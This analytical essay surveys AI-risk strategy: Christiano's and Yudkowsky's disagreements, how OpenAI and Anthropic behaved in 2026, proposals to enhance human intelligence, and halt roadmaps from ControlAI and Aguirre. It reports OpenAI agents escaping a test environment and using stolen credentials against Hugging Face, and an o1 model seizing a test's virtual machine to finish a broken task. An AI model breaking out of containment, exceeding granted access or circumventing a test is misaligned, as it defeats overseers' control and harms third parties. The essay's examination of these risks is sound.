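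Christiano accepts much of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties because people drift toward whatever research is most tractable. Scientists in other fields can pick problems just within reach, but researchers took up alignment because it is important, so nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how research succeeds. He doesn't think Yudkowsky's claims about it are based on the history of science, familiarity with functioning academic fields or research experience, and he cites two failed predictions. Yudkowsky bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, a particle they later found, and he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. These mistakes are a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence that a whole field is making no progress,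 though they don't discredit everything he says about research.

On item 41, Christiano thinks other researchers didn't write such a list because they had better things to do. He says much of it collects points that people had made before. One researcher who commented on his reply couldn't think of any other field with Yudkowsky's entry requirement; nobody tells climate scientists, for example, that they can't contribute unless they discovered climate change independently. The same researcher had written a private list of objections when Yudkowsky's list appeared, and it largely matched Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private. That was a fair question, but the private list also suggests that researchers' public silence was a poor measure of what they were able to think.

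Christiano also doubts that surviving worlds have a plan of the kind Yudkowsky demands, or that Yudkowsky knows what successful plans look like. Yet he admits that no current alignment plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. If the problem is severe and arrives quickly, he would rather start with a plan that looks workable on paper. Yudkowsky's Coral asks Amber's company for little more. Every startup's business plan turns out to be wrong, but writing one shows the founders whether their beliefs fit together, which to test first, and which results should worry them. The two men therefore disagree less about plans than their language suggests, and differ mainly over how long people will be able to keep revising a plan before a mistake becomes fatal.

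Christiano doesn't count on wise institutions either. He thinks there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed AI was dangerous, because humanity can fail at very basic challenges, especially new ones. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but the COVID-19 pandemic made him less confident.

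### How the leading companies behaved in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI said on October 1 that three researchers had left after violating its rules on sensitive information.

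OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who deny any wrongdoing, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep advanced AI possible to monitor, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. OpenAI says that an investigation found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it gave no further details.

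In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the fired researchers warned that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

By Yudkowsky's standard, the dismissals could count for or against OpenAI. A project with good research closure has to act against people who leak its secrets, so the dismissals could count in OpenAI's favor if its account is right. If the researchers are right, the company removed people for the kind of fault-finding that an alignment mindset requires. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three shared. The fear described in the letter would do damage in either case, because staff who are unsure what they may say will report fewer problems.

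There is more evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because the company let METR see internal data. Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models cover, among other things, how much AI is speeding up its research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion on this question, because it relied on a survey with too few responses and overly coarse questions.

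The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

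METR published that review in November. The same month, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers an observed or expected speedup, and Anthropic said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This can be read as a company letting critics in and then raising the alarm before it had to, or as a company that knew in August how close it was to the line and gave the public the more comforting side of its estimate. Under either reading, Coral would object that a safety argument shouldn't depend on whether a badly measured number is 1.9 or 2.1, and that the precautions should be good enough for both. An early warning threshold is meant to achieve this by leaving time to act before the danger arrives, but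 it works only if the company announces that it has crossed the threshold as soon as that is plausible.

The terms of METR's access show how secrecy conflicts with outside checks. For an earlier, lighter review of the same August report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage but made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For the larger study of research speed, METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and it could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said its extensive redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Yudkowsky asks for that kind of secrecy in his essay, but it also means that the public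 has to take METR's word for its conclusions.

Anthropic's share offering gives some evidence about who is in command. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that the seven founders will keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust will appoint most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Outside investors would therefore find it hard to make the company act recklessly, but little would stop the founders from running it recklessly.

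The filing is less encouraging about the common good. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A company can sincerely believe that the world is safer with it in the lead, but if every company believes this about itself, none of them will slow down.

Money is no longer the obstacle it was in 2017. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in three months and has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. But Yudkowsky wanted resources to gain a lead of about two years, and the top companies' public models are nearly tied.

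On operational security, the Hugging Face incident shows that OpenAI failed to keep its own agents inside a test, but it provides little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model from OpenAI or anyone else. The adequate level of alignment mindset requires that a safety lead be able to stop a major launch against the chief executive's wishes, and nothing in the public record shows whether a safety lead at one of these companies could. The record is also biased in favor of companies that admit no outsiders. Much of the public evidence against Anthropic comes from evaluators it invited in, so a developer that had never given METR access would look better by comparison.

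## Making humans more intelligent before solving alignment

Yudkowsky thinks that hardly anyone can do useful alignment research and that nobody knows how to teach people to do it. He and Soares therefore suggest making some people more intelligent than anyone is now. A LessWrong comment collected in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* repeats his list of the three most important projects. The first is to prevent anyone from creating superintelligence in the near and medium term, and the second is to make adults smarter.

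He and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website. They think people at the present level of intelligence can't tell whether they have solved alignment, though they don't think it is unsolvable. Alchemists had the same trouble. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from wrongly believing you know, but the alchemists were reliably fooled. Scientists still hold on to pet theories until experiments force them to stop, which is usually harmless because most wrong theories don't kill everyone.

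A few people have done better. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before clocks on satellites could show its effects directly. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalizing, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would.

AI companies hope to have AI assistants solve alignment instead. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers can't would already be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no correct answers to train it on and no way to check its proposals. There would be less doubt about a more intelligent human's motives, because the smartest people have the same basic social feelings as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" in this sense.

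Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that people become better judges of their own ideas as they become more intelligent. This is doubtful, and they offer no evidence for it. Einstein spent roughly the last thirty years of his life on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Someone smarter might have given up sooner, or might have found better reasons to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the plan is uncertain and deserves far more investment than it gets, alongside other approaches that don't rely on AI.

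### Five routes to higher intelligence

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt), compares ways to make humans more intelligent. Benson-Tilsen, who moved into this field from AI alignment, wants many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 205 on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About one person in a trillion would reach that score by chance, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived.

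The table adds embryo selection, which his overview mentions only in passing. The delays for the first two routes include the 20 to 25 years a child needs to become a researcher.

| Route | How it works | Possible gain | Delay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Parents choose the embryo with the best genetic score | About 3 to 6 IQ points | 20 to 25 years | Siblings' scores differ too little |
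| Germline engineering | Scientists make a baby from a cell with many favorable variants | About 50 points | 25 to 35 years | Nobody can reliably prepare such a cell to develop normally |
| Adult gene editing | Doctors edit the brain cells of a living adult | 30 to 45 points at most | Unknown, but no childhood to wait for | Getting the editing tools into enough brain cells safely |
| Brain interfaces | Electrodes link distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains | Unknown | Unknown, but no childhood to wait for | Too few connections, and electrodes kill neurons |
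| Brain emulation | Engineers scan a brain, simulate it and improve the software | Unknown, possibly very large | Unknown | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons |

Benson-Tilsen is confident that germline engineering will work. It changes the cells a child grows from, so the child's descendants inherit the changes too. Scientists could edit the DNA of stem cells, assemble a set of the best chromosomes, or repeatedly put cells through the gene shuffling that normally produces eggs and sperm, keeping the best cells each time. He calculates that ten standard deviations of selection on a genetic score would raise IQ by about 50 points. The main bottleneck is the cell's epigenetic state, the chemical marks that help determine which genes it uses, because a cell with the wrong marks won't grow into a healthy baby even if its genes are excellent.

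A gain of 50 points is less than his goal requires. It would bring a child of average parents to about 150, a level that roughly one person in 2,300 already reaches. Reaching 205 would require either parents whose children would average 155 without intervention or a much better genetic score. The estimate also assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

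Editing adults' genes is faster because no child has to grow up first, but many of the relevant genes have their effect before adulthood. The editing tools can also damage DNA, and many cells never receive the edits. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant who works on gene editing reported slow but significant progress, including several new ways to make editing more efficient.

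Benson-Tilsen estimates that brain interfaces would need more than a million connections to make a major difference to problem-solving. Existing implants provide fewer than ten thousand. He doesn't expect much from connecting a brain to a computer, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help a person think. Connecting two people's brains might need far fewer electrodes, but he isn't sure it would make them much better at philosophy.

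Brain emulation has the widest range of outcomes. Engineers could speed up or duplicate a simulated researcher, but a half-working emulation could be a major advance toward AGI. The parts of the brain most involved in values may also be the hardest to reproduce accurately. In the LessWrong comments on Benson-Tilsen's *Overview*, a reader cited a prediction market with emulation at a 48% chance by 2039. Another replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders prefer bets that pay off soon.

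### What embryo selection can add

Companies including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus already offer parents embryo selection for traits ranging from intelligence to heart disease (Live Science, 2026). After in vitro fertilization (IVF), a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose an embryo with a high score.

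If the score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ across the population, the predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*². Siblings differ less because they have the same parents, and their predictions have about half the variance. With *n* embryos, the expected gain is therefore

gain = *i*ₙ × 15 × √(*R*²/2),

where *i*ₙ is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For ten embryos, *i*ₙ is about 1.54. A score that explained 10% of the variance would have a spread of about 3.4 points among siblings and would give a gain of about 5.2 points.

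*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* reports a somewhat better predictor, which combines a score for intelligence with one for years of education. It explained 12% of the variance in general cognitive ability at age 25, and 15% when the researchers combined measurements from several ages, which reduces noise. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 5.7 points if the predictor explains 12% of the variance and 6.3 if it explains 15%.

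Both figures are probably too high. A score can predict ability partly because it identifies people from well-off families, which doesn't help parents choose between their own embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that researchers must test a score on siblings to see how much of its predictive power remains. If three-quarters of the effect remained, the gain at 12% would fall to about 4.2 points.

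Most couples also don't have ten embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a 2026 study, applied disease scores to embryos from real IVF cycles and found only modest shifts. The largest were in cycles that produced several usable embryos. With three embryos, the gain in the IQ example is about 3.1 points before correcting for family background.

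The writer Gwern estimated that selecting from ten embryos with the best genetic predictor of 2016 would add about 3 IQ points, and that the method could add at most about 9 with perfect knowledge of the common variants measurable at the time. Predictors have therefore improved considerably in a decade, but this ceiling remains low. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also describes the benefit as limited for traits such as intelligence. It is more optimistic about disease, because choosing the lowest-risk embryo could reduce the risk of some illnesses by almost half.

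A small average gain still has a larger effect on the number of extremely intelligent people. If selection simply added 5.7 IQ points, a child's chance of reaching an IQ of 160 would rise from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 7,000. But if 1% of parents used it, that generation would have only about 4% more such people. Embryo selection can't supply the researchers whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

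### Why this route needs a halt

A child conceived in December 2026 would be ready to do research between about 2047 and 2052. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to overtake human researchers long before then. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather do research with AI alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

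Their forecast changed abruptly. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding, a weaker milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR published its estimate of research speed at Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this by November below 4%.

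The model's earlier forecast was badly wrong, and this one may be too, in either direction. The separate methods in the November update predict a superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The child would still be an infant at the latest of these dates, and would still be at school even if the forecast were fifteen years too early.

In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen rejects forecasts that give more than an 80% chance of AGI within fifteen years, because he hasn't heard a clear case that researchers have found what a smarter-than-human general intelligence needs. He also argues that people who expect AGI soon have left reprogenetics badly underfunded. If there is a real chance that AGI is 40 or 50 years away, developing reprogenetics ten years earlier could still matter. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* found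 this partly persuasive, but noted that the argument is much weaker if AGI arrives within fifteen years. Evidence METR gathered in 2026 makes the longer timelines less likely, though it doesn't rule them out.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by putting the halt first. They write that human enhancement is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside an AI race. Even much smarter researchers would probably need years or decades to solve alignment. They also invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway and argue about enhancement later.

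The halt would have to last a long time. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) lists ways enhancement might increase the danger from AI. In a comment on it, he guesses that scientists could develop strong genetic enhancement in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion. The children would then have to grow up, and the halt might need to last 45 years to give them a decade to work on alignment. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 40% chance of lasting that long. At 5% a year, the chance would be about 10%. If enhancement worked on adults, these odds would be much better, because the halt would need to last only long enough to develop the technology and do the alignment work.

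Benson-Tilsen also hopes that enhancement would make a halt easier to maintain. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that if millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AGI for the same benefits. This could help persuade the public but seems less likely to persuade a company, which can copy an AI in minutes but would have to wait decades for a human genius who might work elsewhere.

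### Safety, consent and inequality

Evolution has been adjusting the human brain for a very long time, so a simple genetic change that would make people smarter but hasn't spread may have a hidden drawback. Benson-Tilsen answers that some of these drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that used more energy would have been a burden when food was scarce but is hardly one now. Some variants may also be rare only because natural selection is too weak to remove every slightly harmful mutation. These are good reasons to think some improvements are possible, but they don't show which ones are safe. One reader of his overview feared that the genetic methods would produce highly intelligent but deeply depressed people.

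Another commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected that one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone tried larger changes, and guessed that the process would take about fifty years. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is too pessimistic. Every precaution that delays the first large group of enhanced researchers also means the halt in AI development has to last longer, so governments would face pressure to accept more risk to the children.

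Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the children can't consent, but replies that scientists could also choose genes that make them exceptionally healthy and sane. That would be good for the children, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the plan would create them partly to solve a problem for everyone else. Methods that enhance adults avoid this difficulty. He still favors the reproductive methods in *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification*, about a funding round for such work, because he thinks they are the most likely to work and could also reduce disease.

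The law is another obstacle. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) discusses whether governments should ban embryo selection or allow it with caution, and mentions past criticism that selecting embryos by sex reinforced discrimination against women. In the exchange about timing, Benson-Tilsen's correspondent suspected that scientists would have to do the more ambitious work in a small, advanced country willing to leave them alone, such as Singapore or Costa Rica.

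Several readers also worried about inequality. One wrote that the list of methods filled them with terror, because few people in the world would have access and the gap between rich and poor would grow. Benson-Tilsen agrees that technology that empowers a small group is dangerous, since that group can escape everyone else's control. He wants enhancement to be widely available, and thinks it would be wrong, and mostly impossible, to reserve it for people of good character. But he roughly estimates that one of the germline methods would cost $100,000, which few families could afford without help.

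### Whom enhanced people would help

His commitment to open access creates a problem for the strategy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of enhanced researchers chosen by some institution for their visible altruism. If anyone can use the technology, many enhanced people will do other things, including AI research. *HIA and X-risk part 2* explains why this could make matters worse. AI research offers money and status, and its researchers can try many ideas in parallel and quickly see which ones work. Alignment researchers have to understand many constraints before they can contribute, and they get little feedback. Many more fairly smart people would therefore speed up AI more than alignment, which needs a few extraordinary ones.

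A halt would reduce this risk but not remove it, because enhanced researchers could still work secretly on better algorithms with ordinary computers. That work depends heavily on new ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up more than it would most research. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter researchers would more easily see that they were building something lethal, and would stop. This helps only if the pessimists are right about the danger and the researchers aren't clever enough to talk themselves out of believing it, a risk he accepts.

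Enhanced people could also want power for themselves. A commenter in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies* objects that smarter humans would be a second species, and that people often show little compassion for animals they consider less intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a power grab is a reasonable worry, but answer that modestly enhanced people would have the same kind of brain and emotions as everyone else. They consider the risk manageable if these people start out altruistic, become smarter only slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

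A human is a much better starting point than a neural network whose motives nobody can read. But Yudkowsky's doubt that an AI will keep behaving well as it becomes more intelligent also applies, less strongly, to people. Experience with geniuses is a fairly good guide to people slightly beyond Einstein, but a weaker guide to someone with an IQ of 205, whom nobody has ever met. The case for enhancing humans also depends on institutions good enough to supervise people more intelligent than their supervisors, and the pessimists think humanity has no institution fit to supervise an AI project.

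### Whether intelligence is what is missing

Millions of people are already very intelligent, and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* made this point with a rough estimate of how many people have an IQ above 145, and concluded that intelligence does little for strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and act on them. Ten years ago, one could say that these people had never thought about AI, but that explanation is much weaker in 2026. On this view, smarter people would give humanity harder strategic problems without making it better at solving them. Benson-Tilsen answered that he was still thinking the question through, but guessed that enhancement would be very valuable, as would finding ways to improve traits other than intelligence.

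He had already described a similar worry using the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would be dangerous unless it also gained an adult's self-control. Scientists can select for IQ because they can measure it, but they have no comparable test of wisdom.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he replies that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, so better brains should help with them. He also asks critics whether making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk. If it wouldn't, people would now have to be exactly as intelligent as they should be, which would be an odd coincidence. His later list offers an answer, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change in either direction could disrupt them.

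His strongest argument is that extra intelligence helps most with problems that allow only one try. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can keep failing until something works, but someone trying to build a safe one may have to get it right the first time by thinking, so extra intelligence should help the second person more. That would be true if both worked alone with equal resources. In practice, an industry funds the first person's work and rewards each success, and more intelligence might only help that industry reach a dangerous AI sooner.

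## Roadmaps by other pessimists, 2023 to 2025

Others besides MIRI have asked for a halt that could last decades. Three outside plans share much of MIRI's diagnosis and set out what humanity would have to stop doing. The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also wrote *The Compendium* that year with Connor Leahy, a founder of the AI company Conjecture, and three others. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, published *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025.

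In 2023, Miotti and several coauthors had proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in two papers that *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites. MAGIC would be a secure international institution that did safety research and could halt AI development in an emergency. A worldwide cap on the computing power used for training would end the race between companies, and developers would have to show that a dangerous experiment was safe enough before they ran it. *A Narrow Path* keeps much of this but starts with national laws, which a country can pass without waiting for others.

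### A Narrow Path: 20 years without superintelligence

The plan has three phases. In the first, countries prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create international institutions strong enough to keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry or cheating. In the third, researchers develop what ControlAI calls transformative AI, which would be very powerful but remain a tool under human control.

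Miotti explains the figure of 20 years in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He uses a definite number partly to test the plan, by asking whether the measures together would hold for that long instead of whether each would help a little. He also thinks governments need about that long to build new institutions and a new science, though he knows people who consider it too short. He expected superintelligence within 3 to 15 years if nobody intervened, so the ban would have to hold for at least five years after his latest date.

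Four conditions have to hold during the 20 years. ControlAI turned them into policies for individual governments in a short brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

| Condition | Reason | Policy that enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| No AIs improving AIs | An AI could get past any fixed limit by producing a stronger AI | A ban on using trained AIs to improve other trained AIs |
| No AIs that can break out of their environment | Restrictions are useless if the AI can leave the place where they apply | A ban on such AIs, and on any outside access that a regulator considers unsafe |
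| No unbounded AIs | Developers can't guard against abilities they don't know about | Before running an AI, the developer must make a safety case: an argument that it won't use dangerous abilities |
| No AIs that surpass humans at general tasks | Nobody knows how to control one | A direct ban, backed by licenses for training, large data centers and applications |

Miotti's example of a breakout comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. Testers gave the model a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve because it was broken. The model gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It never left the server, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti wants outside inspectors to decide such cases because a company has an interest in calling them harmless.

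The condition about unbounded AIs is modeled on ordinary engineering. The builders of a bridge can calculate how many cars it will carry before anyone drives across it. A developer can be similarly confident that a network trained only on pictures of tumors won't hack a bank. Miotti thinks developers could make comparable arguments about general systems. For example, they might show that a model had seen no chemistry in training and hadn't worked any out from its other data, though the second part would be very hard to show. If a regulator applied the rule strictly, most of today's general-purpose models would probably fail, so this condition may restrict companies more than the explicit ban on superintelligence does.

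ControlAI's plan would require a license for any training run above 10²⁵ operations and for any data center that could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100 H100 chips. A data center of that size would need more than three years for a training run that large, so the regulator would know about the hardware long before its owner could complete such a run. Applications built on licensed models would also need a license, but the regulator would automatically approve those that don't make the model much more capable. MIRI's draft treaty is stricter and bans all training above 10²⁴ operations. But ControlAI's four prohibitions apply to models of any size, and the regulator could punish violations by revoking licenses, deleting AI systems and prosecuting the people responsible.

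Like Yudkowsky, Miotti cites the controls on nuclear weapons to argue that a ban would not require tyranny. He adds that waiting would lead to more surveillance, because monitoring a few large data centers is much less intrusive than monitoring every house.

The international phase is modeled on nuclear inspections. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would track the world's computing power and check that each country enforced the safety conditions. The final phase depends on a science of intelligence that doesn't exist yet. Miotti compares AI today to physics before thermometers, when people could tell hot from cold but couldn't measure the difference. AI developers can similarly tell that one model is smarter than another, but they can't calculate what the next one will be able to do.

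### How much the self-improvement ban covers

Miotti considers the ban on AIs improving AIs essential because the other limits would soon have little effect without it. One LessWrong reader argued that ControlAI should drop the ban because it adds little protection beyond the other three conditions and would be either too unpopular for governments to pass or, after enough exceptions, too weak to matter.

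ControlAI replied that the ban covers only "found systems", which are AIs that a computer finds through mathematical optimization, such as gradient descent, rather than software that people write. A person could still improve an AI, and handwritten code could still improve other handwritten code. ControlAI said the ban didn't affect most ordinary software and affected only a very small part of AI activity. The reader answered that nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT, is a found system, so the ban was still fairly onerous.

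Both descriptions can be accurate. Under the ban, people could use ChatGPT to write a letter or plan a holiday, but OpenAI couldn't use it to build the next ChatGPT. Most of the burden would fall on the companies the policy is meant to restrain. The ban could also reach further than ControlAI intends. If a hospital has a language model label 10,000 scans and trains a small tumor detector on the labels, one found system has improved another, although nothing dangerous has happened.

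Miotti admits the line is hard to draw. His proposal would clearly forbid GPT-4 from giving considerable help in developing GPT-5, clearly allow an AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, and leave the cases in between to the courts. He doesn't cover the use of AI to design computer chips, which can also speed up AI development.

The ban has become more relevant and harder to adopt since Miotti wrote it. METR's 2026 study suggests that AI is now considerably speeding up work at Anthropic, which is the process he wanted to prevent. A government that adopted the ban now would take away a tool that leading companies depend on, and they would resist much more strongly than they might have in 2024.

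### The Compendium: why the race continues

*The Compendium* is more an explanation than a plan. In their summary, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues say the race to build AGI comes from a belief that whoever builds it first will gain extreme power. They say that rich people with strong ideological motives drive the race and large technology companies back it, and they predict that nations soon will too.

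Leahy and his four coauthors think companies already have the ideas to build AGI and need only more chips, power and data. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* gives the same account. Engineers grow modern AIs by feeding them enormous amounts of data, and can produce a new ability without understanding it. Leahy and his coauthors expect an intelligence explosion once an AI can do everything a person can do on a computer, including AI research.

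Ideas must matter as well as resources, because better algorithms have repeatedly let developers do more with the same chips. The diagnosis that resources are the only bottleneck is convenient for anyone who wants a halt, since it would mean governments could stop the race by controlling chips.

According to Leahy and colleagues, coexisting with a superintelligence would require breakthroughs worthy of Nobel Prizes, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that resist scientific understanding. They suspect there isn't enough time, though their summary doesn't describe alignment as impossible. They also say that companies in the race have co-opted many efforts to make AI safe or regulate it. Yudkowsky's list names particular obstacles that a researcher could try to remove, while Leahy and colleagues judge the total amount of work. Their judgment is harder to test, but it could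 still be right if one of Yudkowsky's obstacles turned out to be manageable.

*The Compendium* asks much more of ordinary readers than Yudkowsky's list does. Its advice covers civic action, communication and coordination with others who are worried. A LessWrong reader observed that most of it was for people outside government and asked what those inside should do. The writers had also left a more serious gap. According to the reply, they had cut, at the last minute, a section on how all these activities would add up to preventing extinction.

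ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* supplies much of that missing argument. Under the plan, campaigners draft specific policies, then explain the danger to every relevant lawmaker, official, journalist and civic group and ask each to take a position. Countries pass domestic bans, each of which adds to the pressure for a treaty. Anyone can take part without joining ControlAI.

ControlAI tried this first in Britain. In less than three months, more than 20 members of Parliament from several parties supported its campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That is a high success rate for a short meeting about human extinction, but the supporters are a small share of Parliament, since the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Supporting a campaign is also far easier for a politician than voting for a law that a major industry opposes.

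### Keep the Future Human: autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI would be disastrous even if researchers solved alignment. An obedient AGI would still do whatever its owner wanted, and governments would see any rival with one as a threat to their existence.

Aguirre lists four ways a race can end: the racers stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to; one wins and prevents the others from continuing; they destroy each other's ability to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He rejects winning for much the same reason that Christiano objects to pivotal acts. Other states would try to steal or destroy the leading project, and sabotage could easily escalate to war. He concludes that stopping is the only ending humans should want, and that governments will choose it once they see the race as suicidal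 instead of winnable. He thinks the United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar change near the end of the Cold War, when they realized that a nuclear winter would ruin even a country whose attack went unanswered.

Aguirre also doubts that anyone could stay in control of a superintelligence. He asks the reader to imagine running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times faster. To mock the plan to have each generation of AI align the next, he describes a fern trying to control General Motors. The fern persuades a first grader to look after it, the first grader writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its executives happen to care about ferns. The comparison shows how a goal could get lost along the way, but unlike the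 fern, developers can test each generation before they rely on it.

Aguirre would bar AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of top human experts. Such an AI could replace people entirely. A self-driving car has autonomy but does only one thing. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. A very knowledgeable chatbot that only answers questions has generality and intelligence without autonomy. Each of these systems can be useful, though he considers systems with two of the properties riskier than systems with one.

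He proposes four measures:

- Developers would report any model that uses more than 10²⁵ operations, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second.
- Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI's output at 10²⁷ operations and its speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, and could adjust both limits.
- Companies that build or run AI with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning that they would have to pay for any harm it did even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable, and judges could order a dangerous project to stop.
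- A new agency would license AI in tiers. For the most capable systems, developers would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and control before they started building.

The cap on total computation is a thousand times higher than the limit in MIRI's draft and was above what companies had used to train any model by March 2025. At the maximum speed, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips, a system would reach the cap in about 116 days. Aguirre intends these limits to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doesn't expect them to stop AGI, which might need less computation, so he relies on liability and licensing for that.

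A developer could escape strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Aguirre hopes companies would then invest in such systems. He wants liability first because it can begin quickly, whereas the European Union took about three and a half years to pass its AI Act after proposing it. But no company can pay for the extinction of humanity, and executives who think a disaster is unlikely won't fear being sued for it. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong tool for the largest risks and that regulation eventually has to take over.

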